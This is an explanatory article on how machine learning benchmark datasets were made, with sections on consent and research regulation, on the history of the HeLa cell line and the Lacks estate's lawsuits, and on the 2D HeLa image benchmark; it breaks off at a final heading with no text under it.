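# How Machine Learning Benchmark Datasets Were Made: Provenance, Consent and the People in the Data

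## What benchmark datasets are, and what provenance and consent mean

A benchmark dataset is a fixed, shared collection of examples on which researchers score different methods to compare the results. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computing in which people build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples can be photographs, medical records, census answers, recorded speech or conversations with a chatbot. Many describe particular people or came from their bodies, writing or behaviour. These people are called data subjects. Some agreed to take part in research. Others agreed to something else, such as hospital treatment, and many never learned that a dataset existed.

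### A small example

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct digit. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes its usual form as a training set of 60,000 images, which researchers may use however they like to fit a program, and a test set of 10,000, which they use only to measure error. Researchers need a separate test set because a program that merely stored every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but might fail on new ones. The error rate is the share of test images that the program labels wrongly.

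In February 1999 Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's makers, had a table of error rates on his website. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results for each digit and picks the highest total, got 12.0 per cent wrong, or 1,200 images. A nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training images and copies their label, got 5.0 per cent wrong. The best entry, a combination of neural networks, got 0.7 per cent wrong, or 70 images. All three methods were tested on the same 10,000 digits, so easier handwriting can't explain the gaps between them. Small gaps are less reliable, because the chance selection of test digits would typically move a score like the winner's by about nine images, and the runner-up, at 0.8 per cent, was only ten images behind.

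Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date the use of datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s, after the field began. American funders had by then grown wary of artificial intelligence because researchers kept promising more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, responded by having the government's standards institute prepare shared speech data and judging his programme by the results. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began offering a collection of small datasets for anyone to download, which grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

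### Why a few datasets dominate

Researchers have since published thousands of datasets, and most of them find few users. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured the imbalance with records from Papers With Code, a catalogue of papers and their data that its users largely edited themselves. For each task, such as face recognition or translation, they computed a Gini coefficient, the figure that economists use for inequality of income. If papers use dataset *i* a total of xᵢ times, and the task has n datasets with an average use of x̄, then

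G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

and they multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Zero means that papers use all the datasets equally, and one means that a single dataset takes every use. By 2020 the median task stood at 0.60. A task with five datasets, one of them used 68 times and the other four used eight times each, has exactly that value.

After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses recorded in the catalogue. *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners*, in Communications of the ACM, reports from the same count that eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers.

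Researchers concentrate on a few datasets partly because a score means little until other people have scores on the same examples. Each new user therefore makes a dataset more useful to the next one. Koch and colleagues add that authors find it easier to publish when they beat a known result on a known dataset, and that large collections are expensive to make or need data, such as medical records, that few institutions hold. They accept that some concentration is healthy, but worry that researchers in a field may mistake progress on a handful of datasets for progress in general.

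Researchers also reuse popular datasets for other tasks. In the median computer vision task, about 72 per cent of recorded dataset use was of data made for a different task. For the people in the data, this matters as much as the concentration does, because they gave any consent with the original purpose in mind.

Newer counts mostly agree, at least in well-established fields. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found 226 datasets in 558 articles on whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly. More than 100 of these appeared only once, whereas Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census survey, appeared in 118 articles. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of 73 papers on a method for data in which one category is rare, found that 41 of 491 dataset families accounted for half of all uses. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots,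 Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected 416 test sets from developers' reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only 158 remained after they merged versions and dropped any that fewer than three models used. Two of these, a school mathematics competition called AIME 2025 and a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, were each reported for about half of the models.

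Not every field concentrates on a few benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers on models for satellite images and similar data, which together use 401 different benchmarks. The number of benchmarks used by only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. As the title suggests, nobody in the field can tell which model is best. Concentrating on fewer benchmarks helps other fields make that comparison.

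### Datasets as infrastructure

In 2020 a group mostly at Google Research asked what this reliance does to people's memory of where the data came from. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, proposed a programme of research built on four questions:

- how the makers of datasets describe and justify their decisions;
- what "the histories and contingent conditions of creation of benchmark datasets" are;
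- how particular datasets become authoritative, and what that does to research;
- what habits and norms govern the collecting and labelling of data now.

Contingent conditions are the circumstances in which a dataset was made that could have been different, such as who paid for it, which machines were available, whom its makers knew, and what the law allowed.

These questions rest on the claim that datasets are infrastructure, in the sense that sociologists use the word for water pipes or railway gauges. People build infrastructure for a specific purpose and then build other things on top of it. While it works, its users stop noticing it, although people it serves badly may still be very aware of it. Denton and colleagues argue that the same happens with datasets. Dataset makers make many judgement calls about whom to include and which categories to use, but once enough researchers rely on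 a dataset, they treat it as a neutral scientific object and overlook those judgements. Denton and colleagues compare this to HeLa cells, the laboratory cell line that began with tissue taken from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without her knowledge.

The 2020 paper is a plan of work and offers little evidence of its own; several of the same researchers followed it with a history of ImageNet in 2021. TIMIT, an older speech dataset from Wayne's programme, gives the idea some support but also qualifies it. It holds recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Barocas and colleagues report that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, the electronics company that helped to make the dataset, that 70 per cent were men and that 578 were white. The company's staff were at hand, and nothing about speech recognition required using them. But anyone can still find this out because TIMIT's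 makers documented it thoroughly, so when a field forgets how a dataset was made, it does so out of habit and not as an inevitable result of heavy use.

### Provenance and the kinds of permission

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled them and what was done to them. Without it, a user cannot know what the numbers mean or what the data subjects agreed to. Even a good record may fail to reach the people who need it. Fabris and colleagues describe this problem with German Credit, a set of bank customers' records. Many articles use it to test whether a lending algorithm treats men and women alike, even though published documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a customer's sex from the data.

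The permissions behind a dataset come in several kinds, and they differ in who gives them.

| Kind | Who gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The data subject, after hearing what researchers will do and what the risks are | A volunteer signs a form before a team photographs her for a study of face recognition. |
| Broad consent | The data subject, in advance, for future research not yet specified | A patient lets a hospital keep his scans for later medical studies. |
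| Waiver | An ethics review board, a committee that must approve research on people | A board lets a team read 50,000 old hospital charts without writing to the patients. |
| Publicly available data | Nobody; the researcher relies on open access | A student copies posts from a web forum that anyone can read. |
| Copyright licence | Whoever holds the copyright | A photographer lets strangers reuse her pictures if they credit her. |

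A copyright licence gives permission to use a photograph, but it does not establish that the people in it consented. If a man photographs a friend and her small son at a party, he ordinarily owns the copyright and can license the picture without asking anyone. He might post it on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets strangers copy the work. His friend agreed to a snapshot, not to appear in a collection for training face recognition, and her son was too young to consent at all. The current Creative Commons licences cover copyright and expressly exclude privacy and publicity rights, so the photographer gives up only his own rights. The licences are also irrevocable, so even if the friend persuades him to take the picture down, people who already have a copy may keep using it under the same terms.

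Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, calls the mistake "the Creative Commons fallacy". It is common in practice. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, note the protests that followed when people learned that makers of face datasets had used personal Flickr photographs without the subjects' knowledge.

### The rules for research on people

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors and officials over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for permissible experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The judges had bodily experiments in mind, and the Code contains nothing about records or stored tissue.

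The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. It let guardians consent for patients who could not, and a 1975 revision added review by an independent committee. In 2000 the association extended the declaration to research on identifiable human material and data. Since a 2024 revision, researchers who follow it must also obtain consent for foreseeable secondary use of such data, meaning use beyond the original purpose. The declaration is a statement of professional ethics and has no legal force of its own.

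The rules in the United States followed a scandal that the press exposed in 1972. For forty years, Public Health Service doctors had observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them the truth. Congress set up a commission in 1974, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The commission named three principles: respect for persons, which requires seeking consent; beneficence, which requires weighing risks against benefits; and justice, which requires sharing the burdens and rewards of research fairly. According to the report, consent requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and choose freely.

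In 1991, fifteen federal departments and agencies turned these ideas into a single regulation, the Common Rule, which institutional review boards (IRBs) apply in universities and hospitals. The agencies published a revised version, called the 2018 Requirements, in January 2017, and most institutions had to comply from January 2019. The revision made broad consent a formal option. It also requires researchers who collect identifiable data to state on the consent form whether the data may later be stripped of identifiers and reused without asking again. An earlier draft would have required consent for research on nearly all human tissue samples, even those without names attached, but the agencies dropped that requirement.

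### When data fall outside the Common Rule

The Common Rule does not require consent for most benchmark research. One reason is that it applies to research that a participating agency conducts or funds, so a company that builds a dataset with its own money is normally outside it. Some universities choose to apply the rule to all their research.

The definition of a "human subject" excludes much of the rest. The person must be alive, and the researcher must either obtain information by dealing with that person or obtain or use *identifiable private information*. Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay unpublished, as with a medical record, or if it concerns behaviour in a setting where they can reasonably expect that nobody is recording. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or can readily find out, whose it is. For example,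 a computer scientist might receive scans without names from a hospital that holds the key linking them to patients and has agreed never to release it to her. Because she has not dealt with the patients and cannot tell who they are, the rule does not count her work as research on human subjects, and her board does not have to review it.

If the information is both private and identifiable, an exemption may still apply. In the 1991 text, research on existing data was exempt if the sources were publicly available or if the researcher recorded the information without anything that could identify the subjects. "Existing" meant that the data were already on the shelf when the researcher proposed the study. The revised text dropped that condition, so the exemption now reaches data that a hospital, say, has yet to collect for its own purposes. Any one of four circumstances is enough:

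- the information is publicly available;
- the researcher records it in such a way that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, and neither contacts them nor tries to re-identify them;
- the study only collects and analyses health information, and the American health-privacy law HIPAA already governs that use;
- a federal agency conducts the study, or commissions it, with information that the government gathered for purposes other than research, and certain federal privacy laws protect the data.

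Research that meets none of these goes to the board, which can still waive consent, but only if the risk to subjects is minimal, the waiver would not harm their rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without it. Since the revision, the board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work using data without identifiers.

Much therefore depends on the word "readily", and the best-known warning about it comes from a benchmark. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' tastes and released about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, with numbers in place of names. Barocas and colleagues recount how two researchers, Arvind Narayanan (a co-author of that account) and Vitaly Shmatikov, identified some of the subscribers by matching their ratings with those they had posted under their own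 names on the film site IMDb. Lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest. The Common Rule did not bind Netflix, which was spending its own money, but a university that removed names in the same way could have believed in good faith that it met the test. The revised rule requires the agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

Two further features of the rule favour the makers and users of benchmarks. When a board assesses the risks of a study, it may not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as what police or employers might one day do with a better face-recognition program. The regulation also does not define "publicly available" or set any condition on how the data became public. A hospital team may need a waiver to assemble a set of scans, but once it has posted them for anyone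 to download, later groups can rely on their being public without finding out what the patients were told. European data protection law has no such blanket exemption for public data.

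## HeLa cells and Henrietta Lacks, 1951 to 2026

Biologists were sharing human material freely for decades before anyone posted a benchmark dataset for download. The best-known example is HeLa, a cell line, meaning cells from one donor that laboratories keep growing and sharing. It began in 1951 with tissue from Henrietta Lacks, a 30-year-old Black woman whom doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore were treating for cervical cancer. They didn't ask her permission or tell her that they were keeping some of the tissue for research. She died that October.

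### Who took the cells

Lacks had grown up farming tobacco in southern Virginia and lived with her husband and children in Turner Station, a Black community outside Baltimore. In January 1951 she went to Johns Hopkins, one of the few hospitals in the area that admitted Black patients. Howard Jones, a gynaecologist, found a tumour on her cervix and cut a small sample for diagnosis.

Writers disagree about who took the tissue from Henrietta Lacks that became HeLa. Denton and colleagues, who compared datasets to HeLa cells in 2020, credit George Gey, the head of the hospital's tissue-culture laboratory, as does the Center for Genetics and Society's *Justice for Henrietta Lacks*. Searchable Museum's *Without Consent* says that Lacks's gynecologist, Howard Jones, took the cells and sent them to Gey. The fullest account, the journalist Rebecca Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010),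 names the surgeon Lawrence Wharton Jr. Skloot worked from medical records and interviews with people who had been there.

In Skloot's account, pathologists diagnosed the cancer from Jones's sample, and Lacks came back about a week later for treatment. While she was under anaesthesia, the surgeon on duty, Lawrence Wharton Jr., shaved off two dime-sized pieces of tissue, one from the tumour and one from the healthy cervix beside it. He sewed a tube of radium in place to irradiate the cancer. The pieces were for Richard TeLinde, the head of gynaecology, who was trying to show that a superficial form of cervical cancer could turn into the deadly form. TeLinde had asked Gey to grow normal and cancerous cells for comparison.

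Skloot is probably right that the surgeon took healthy tissue as well as tumor. The title of the first report on the cells by Gey's laboratory, in 1952, includes "cervical carcinoma and normal epithelium", although the normal tissue could have come from other patients, whose samples Gey also had.

Whether the cells came from a diagnostic biopsy or from tissue cut for research changes what Lacks would have had to agree to. Like most press reports, Witte (2026), in *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells*, writes that doctors saved cells from a biopsy, which would make HeLa a leftover of her diagnosis. If Wharton instead took the pieces for TeLinde's project, he cut her for a purpose other than her care. The estate alleges in court that a doctor removed two pieces of her cervix under anaesthesia without any medical need, as McKay (2024) reports in *Henrietta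 Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells*. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023), in a brief supporting the estate, repeats the allegation that this procedure left her infertile. Skloot attributes the infertility to the cancer treatment, and quotes a note in the medical record that Lacks would have refused the treatment if she had known. None of the estate's cases had reached a trial by March 2026, so it has not had to prove these allegations.

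Gey's assistant, Mary Kubicek, cut the tissue into one-millimetre pieces, placed them on clots of chicken plasma in glass tubes and labelled the tubes "HeLa", from the first two letters of each of the patient's names. Margaret Gey, George's wife and a trained surgical nurse, had set the laboratory's rules for keeping cultures sterile. The healthy cells died within days, while the tumour cells kept multiplying. Arizona State University's *HeLa Cell Line* credits Kubicek and both Geys with isolating the line, which George Gey then distributed.

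### From one tumour to a laboratory standard

According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Role of The Johns Hopkins Hospital*, Gey had been collecting cells from every cervical cancer patient at the hospital, and each sample had quickly died. Lacks's cells doubled every 20 to 24 hours. If every cell divides once a day, one cell becomes about a billion (2³⁰) in 30 days.

Ordinary human cells grown in a dish stop dividing after roughly fifty rounds. HeLa cells carry genes from a human papillomavirus, the kind of virus that causes most cervical cancers. Those genes disable two proteins that normally keep damaged cells from dividing. HeLa cells also rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, which in most cells get shorter at each division until the cell can no longer divide.

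Before HeLa, biologists who wanted to test a drug or virus on human cells needed fresh tissue, which varied from patient to patient and soon died. With HeLa, laboratories in different countries could repeat an experiment on descendants of the same cells. Those descendants have since diverged. In 2019 Yansheng Liu and colleagues compared 14 HeLa stocks from 13 laboratories and found that they differed in their chromosomes, gene activity and response to infection.

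Gey sent the cells free to colleagues who asked. Larger quantities came from the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, where a polio charity, now the March of Dimes, paid for a production centre in the early 1950s. A photograph in Georgia State University Library's *Legacy of Henrietta Lacks* shows four technicians there checking cells under microscopes before shipping them. Laboratories needed the cells to test Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. They mixed a vaccinated child's blood serum with live poliovirus and added HeLa cells, which survived if the serum contained enough antibodies to block the virus. Skloot puts the centre's peak output at about 20,000 tubes a week, or six trillion cells. Black scientists and technicians did this work a short distance from the clinics where the Public Health Service was withholding treatment from men with syphilis.

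Some figures for the total mass of HeLa cells are far too large. *Skin in the Game* (Andrews, 2025), an article on the law of human tissue, cites the Lacks family's website for the claim that more than 50 million metric tons have been distributed. A HeLa cell weighs a few billionths of a gram, so Tuskegee was making about 20 kilograms a week and would have needed tens of millions of years to reach that total. The number makes more sense as an estimate of what the cells could have produced if they had all kept dividing.

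Companies began selling the cells in the 1950s. One of the earliest sellers, Microbiological Associates of Maryland, later became part of Invitrogen. Thermo Fisher Scientific bought Invitrogen's successor in 2014. The American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier, listed an order of HeLa cells at $931 in 2024, according to Andrews. The Center for Genetics and Society counts more than 4,000 publications from 2022 and 2023 that involve HeLa cells.

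HeLa cells grow so readily that a stray one on a glove or in a pipette can take over another culture. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler described tests on 18 human cell lines, HeLa among them, that laboratories had recorded as coming from different people. All 18 had the same variant of the enzyme G6PD, a variant known almost only in people of African descent, but at least some of the supposed donors were white. Gartler concluded that HeLa had overrun the other cultures, which meant that researchers had been publishing results about other tissues from experiments on cervical cancer cells. Many researchers rejected his conclusion for years.

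### What was customary in 1951

Johns Hopkins accepts that nobody asked Lacks for her consent. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Upholding the Highest Bioethical Standards* says that in the 1950s there was "no established practice" for informing tissue donors or obtaining their consent. OPB's *Henrietta Lacks’ descendants reach a settlement* (2023) reports that the university calls the collection and use of her cells "an acceptable and legal practice in the 1950s". The university adds that Gey took samples regardless of race or income, that it never sold the cells or profited from them, and that it does not own the cell line.

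In 1951, hospital doctors commonly kept leftover tissue, and no federal regulation required them to ask patients' permission. The Common Rule was not adopted until 1991. The Nuremberg Code dated from 1947, but American doctors mostly regarded it as a judgment on Nazi crimes.

In 1914 New York's highest court declared that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, and hospitals had patients sign consent forms. Skloot reports that Lacks signed one allowing the staff to carry out whatever procedures they considered necessary for her proper care. Taking tissue for TeLinde's project was not part of her care, so the form does not obviously cover it. If Skloot's account is correct, Johns Hopkins has a better defence for keeping the cells than for removing them from her body.

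Its reply on race is also incomplete. Gey may well have collected from every patient, but Lacks was in a segregated ward of a hospital that treated poor people for free. Skloot found that many doctors thought it fair to do research on such patients in return for the treatment. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023), a student newspaper, criticised the university for attributing the whole episode to missing guidelines and leaving out the possible role of her race.

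### What the family learned and what others published

Lacks's family did not know about the cells for about two decades. Magazines and textbooks called the donor "Helen Lane" or "Helen Larson", which kept reporters from finding the family. In 1971, a year after Gey's death, his colleagues published Lacks's real name in a medical journal article about his work.

Skloot dates the family's discovery to 1973, when a guest at a friend's house told Bobbette Lacks, Henrietta's daughter-in-law, that he worked with cells from a woman named Henrietta Lacks. The Center for Genetics and Society gives the year as 1975. Skloot's date fits better with the blood collection that followed. Geneticists needed a reliable way to tell HeLa from the cultures it had contaminated, and blood from close relatives would help them work out which genetic markers Lacks had carried. Victor McKusick, a geneticist at Johns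 Hopkins, had a colleague, Susan Hsu, collect samples from Lacks's husband and children.

The family misunderstood the request. Lacks's widower, who had little schooling, thought at first that scientists had his wife alive in a cell and were experimenting on her. His children believed that the doctors were checking them for the cancer that had killed their mother. Cell contamination had led researchers to take more material from the family, again without the family understanding why. McKusick, Hsu and others published genetic findings from the family's blood in *Science* in 1976.

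Reporters came soon afterwards. In 1976, after scientists had been writing about the cells for 24 years, Michael Rogers told the family's story to general readers in *Rolling Stone*. In 1985 the journalist Michael Gold published *A Conspiracy of Cells*, a book about the contamination that quoted at length from Lacks's medical records and autopsy. Nobody had asked the family, and Lacks's daughter Deborah learned the details of her mother's death from the book. Congress did not pass HIPAA, the health-privacy law, until 1996.

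### The 2013 genome agreement

In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg published the genome sequence of a HeLa line and put the data online. The scientists thanked Lacks in their paper but had not consulted her descendants. American rules would not have required consultation, because the Common Rule protects only living people.

A genome, however, also describes the relatives of the person it came from, because a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of almost every gene. Suppose that Lacks had carried one copy of a rare variant that raises the risk of some disease, and that one person in 500 carries it. Before seeing her genome, a stranger would estimate the chance that any one of her children carries the variant at about one in 500. Afterwards, the estimate would be one in two for each child, one in four for each grandchild and one in eight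 for each great-grandchild, even though none of them had given a sample to the study. If she had carried two copies, every child would have one.

The laboratory at first told the public that nobody could infer anything about Lacks or her descendants from the data. Such inferences do call for some caution, because HeLa cells are tumour cells with extra copies of many chromosomes and mutations that Lacks was not born with. But most of the inherited sequence remains, and known variants are easy to look up. Skloot reported in the *New York Times* that another scientist had put the data into a public website that interprets genetic variants and within minutes received a report full of personal information. The scientist kept the report private.

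After the family objected, the team took the data offline. Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and his staff then negotiated with the family, and in August 2013 they announced an agreement. European Genome-phenome Archive's *HeLa Cell Genome Sequencing Studies* sets out how it works:

1. A scientist asks for access to the sequence data, which the NIH holds in a controlled database, for health, medical or biomedical research.
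2. A working group checks the request against the terms of use. The group began with six members, two of them from the Lacks family.
3. The working group reports to a committee that advises the NIH director, and the committee makes a recommendation.
4. The director decides. Approval lasts for one year.

The family thus takes part in the review but has no veto, and it receives no payment. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes the agreement more broadly, as requiring permission to use HeLa cells in any NIH-funded research. The archive's terms cover only sequence data, and scientists can order the cells from a catalogue. A laboratory without NIH funding could also sequence the cells again and publish the result.

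Collins insisted that the NIH was "not setting a precedent" for other stored specimens without names, but in the same discussion he called the idea that nobody could identify such specimens "increasingly illusory". The two statements are hard to reconcile except on practical grounds. Hospitals and laboratories hold tissue from a very large number of people, and most of those donors' relatives, unlike the Lacks family, have not been made known by a bestselling book. When the US agencies revised the Common Rule four years later, they left research on unnamed specimens largely outside it.

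### The estate's lawsuits

The 2013 agreement did not include money, and in 2021 the estate began suing companies for it. Ron Lacks, Henrietta's grandson, acts for the estate. All the cases went to the federal court in Maryland.

| Company | Sued | What the estate objected to | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermo Fisher Scientific | October 2021 | Selling products that contain HeLa cells, at least 12 by the estate's count | Settlement, August 2023 |
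| Ultragenyx | August 2023 | Using HeLa cells to develop gene therapies | Still open after the Viatris settlement |
| Novartis | August 2024 | Profiting from the HeLa line | Settlement, February 2026 |
| Viatris | August 2024, in the same suit as Novartis | Testing a herpes drug and an antidepressant on HeLa cells | Settlement, March 2026 |

Doctors at Johns Hopkins had taken the cells long before, so the estate could not easily accuse these companies of taking them. It instead claimed unjust enrichment, which means that the defendant has a gain it would be unfair to keep. The usual remedy is to hand over the gain, and in its suit against Novartis the estate sought all the net profit from commercialising the cell line. According to ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's 'immortal' cells*, a plaintiff in Maryland must show that she conferred a benefit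 on the defendant, that the defendant knew of it, and that keeping it without paying would be inequitable in the circumstances.

Ultragenyx, a California company that works on rare diseases, has fought the estate's lawsuit hardest. Makers of gene therapies can add a treatment gene to HeLa cells, together with the genes for the shell of a harmless virus. The cells then produce virus particles that carry the treatment gene, and the manufacturer collects and purifies the particles. Patients receive the virus, not the cells, which helps explain one of the defences McKay reports, that Ultragenyx has never sold a consumer product made from HeLa cells. The company also argued that the estate had sued decades too late and had sued the wrong defendant, because scientists at Johns Hopkins gave the cells away all over the world.

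In May 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss the estate's case against Ultragenyx. She held that the estate had pleaded all three elements, which means only that it could win if the facts it alleged turned out to be true. The company's knowledge matters because a person who buys something in good faith, unaware that it was stolen, usually has a good defence. The estate's lawyers allege that Ultragenyx knew how doctors had obtained the cells and used them anyway. Fierce Pharma's *'Like a dairy farm treats cows'* reports their argument that scientists generally understood that the line came from experiments on Black patients at Johns Hopkins, even before outsiders knew Lacks's name.

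But if everyone knew, the family knew too, and it waited more than forty years before suing anyone. Maryland gives most plaintiffs three years to sue. The estate relies on a state law that prevents an out-of-state company from using the time limit as a defence if it does business in Maryland without registering there. Ultragenyx replied that the law discriminates against companies from other states and so violates the commerce clause of the US Constitution. Maryland's attorney general joined the case to defend the law. On 3 March 2025 Boardman upheld it (Law360, *Md. Federal Judge Rejects Challenge To State Statute*, 2025). In the order that accompanied her opinion, she also refused to let the company appeal immediately (Boardman, *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*, 2025).

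That ruling deals with timing and does not settle whether Ultragenyx owes anything. Seeger Weiss, one of the estate's law firms, still listed the case as active after the Viatris settlement.

The other companies settled. Thermo Fisher had told the court that only a "handful" of its many products were related to HeLa. It reached an agreement on 31 July 2023, after a closed conference before a magistrate judge that ran late into the evening. The family announced the agreement the next day, which would have been Lacks's 103rd birthday. Novartis followed in February 2026. Viatris never answered the allegations in court. In March, it and the estate agreed to a dismissal that bars the estate from bringing the same case again (Brittain, 2026, *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research*). All three agreements are confidential.

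### Moore v. Regents and the questions still open

The leading American court decision on whether people own cells taken from their bodies went against the patient, John Moore. Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. In 1976 David Golde, his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended removing his spleen, and surgeons there did so. For seven years Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow and other samples. Golde told Moore that the visits were for his health, and did not mention that he was using the cells to develop a cell line. The university patented the line in 1984. Golde received shares in a biotechnology company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

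Moore sued for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, and a California appeal court allowed the claim in 1988. The state's supreme court reversed that decision in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). The majority found no earlier decision that gave patients ownership of cells after removal, and regarded the patented cell line as the researchers' creation, distinct from the cells in Moore's body. Its main concern was scientists who obtain cells in good faith. Conversion does not require fault, so they could be liable for a failure of consent that they had no way of discovering.

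The court did let Moore sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests, and held that a doctor seeking consent must reveal any research or financial interest that could affect his judgement. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, thought this a poor substitute because it gave the patient no claim against companies that later used the cells and no share in the profits. Moore later said of the researchers, "they owned a part of me that I could never recover". Andrews remarks that cells do seem to be property, "just not the individual's property", and notes that the American Type Culture Collection sells Moore's cell line too.

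The claim allowed in *Moore* is of little use to Lacks's estate. Her doctors are dead, and the companies never treated her, so they owed her no disclosure. The estate can instead sue the companies for unjust enrichment, and its allegation that they knew how doctors had obtained the cells also addresses the Californian court's concern about innocent researchers. The nearest precedent is *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003). Families affected by Canavan disease, a fatal brain disorder of children, had given tissue and money to a researcher whose hospital then patented the gene and charged for tests. A federal judge in Florida dismissed their claims for conversion and lack of informed consent but allowed unjust enrichment to proceed. But that case also settled, and unlike Lacks's estate, the families had dealt directly with the people they sued.

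A settlement binds only the parties, so the Lacks agreements do not establish that any company was unjustly enriched. They also leave open whether a firm that acquired cells lawfully must pay the donor's heirs, and how much of a drug's profit a court should attribute to one cell line when chemists, clinical trials and other materials also contributed. A decision against Ultragenyx would begin to answer these questions, though only under Maryland law. The registration rule that allowed the case to proceed would not help someone suing a company that had registered.

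The agreements may also govern future use, since the estate had asked the court to stop Viatris from using HeLa cells without the estate's permission. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three companies now needs the family's consent. Other laboratories can still order the cells without asking the family.

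## Images of HeLa cells as test data for machine learning

HeLa cells entered machine learning as photographs. In the late 1990s, Michael Boland and Robert Murphy, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wanted a program that could tell from a picture of a cell where a protein was. A protein's location is a clue to what it does. For example, a protein in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, probably helps with that process. Biologists were judging such pictures by eye, which was too slow for the thousands of proteins in a human cell.

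The group's first test images showed hamster ovary cells. It switched to HeLa because biologists had studied the line for so long that more antibodies were available for it, and because HeLa cells are larger and flatter, which makes for better pictures. Denton and colleagues compare benchmark datasets to model organisms such as the fruit fly, which biologists use partly because they are cheap and easy to handle. Biologists had used HeLa in that way for nearly fifty years before images of it became a benchmark.

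### The 2D HeLa dataset

*A neural network classifier capable of recognizing the patterns of all major subcellular structures* (Boland and Murphy, 2001) describes the image collection now called 2D HeLa. To make such images, a biologist preserves the cells chemically and opens their membranes so that antibodies can get in. Each kind of antibody sticks to one protein and carries a dye that glows under the microscope. The microscope picks up blurred light from above and below the plane in focus, so the team removed the blur by computer. They then cropped the images by hand so that each showed one cell, and subtracted the background.

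The ten classes cover all the major structures inside a cell. The counts for the nine proteins come from *MicroCLIP* (Ruan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reused the images. The DNA class makes up the rest of the usual total of 862 images.

| Structure | What it does | What the stain marks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actin filaments | Give the cell its shape | Actin | 98 |
| Microtubules | Serve as tracks for transport | Tubulin | 91 |
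| Endosomes | Sort material from outside the cell | Transferrin receptor | 91 |
| Golgi apparatus | Packages proteins | Giantin | 87 |
| Nucleus | Holds the chromosomes | DNA | 87 |
| Endoplasmic reticulum | Makes proteins and fats | One of its membrane proteins | 86 |
| Golgi apparatus | Packages proteins | GPP130 | 85 |
| Lysosomes | Break down waste | LAMP2 | 84 |
| Nucleolus | Builds the parts of ribosomes | Nucleolin | 80 |
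| Mitochondria | Supply energy | An outer-membrane protein | 73 |

The Golgi apparatus appears twice because the makers wanted to know whether a program could separate two patterns that look almost the same.

Boland and Murphy first turned each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that do not depend on the cell's position or orientation. Zernike moments measure how closely the brightness follows each of a set of mathematical patterns on a disc. Haralick features summarise how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. Neighbouring pixels nearly always match in a smooth grey area but often differ where there are fine bright threads. Boland and Murphy also designed features of their own. They then trained a small neural network on the features rather than on the pixels, and tested it on cells not used in training.

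The network labelled 83 per cent of single cells correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. It reached 98 per cent on sets of identically prepared cells, because the most common label in a set is more reliable than any single label. For example, at 83 per cent accuracy with independent errors, at least two of three cells will get the right label 92 per cent of the time.

Murphy's group gave the task to a biologist who knew cell structure but had never analysed such images. After practising until the score stopped rising, the biologist also scored 83 per cent on single cells. This is weak evidence about experts because it comes from one person. The biologist could not tell the two Golgi proteins apart, whereas the group's later programs did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

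### How later papers reused it

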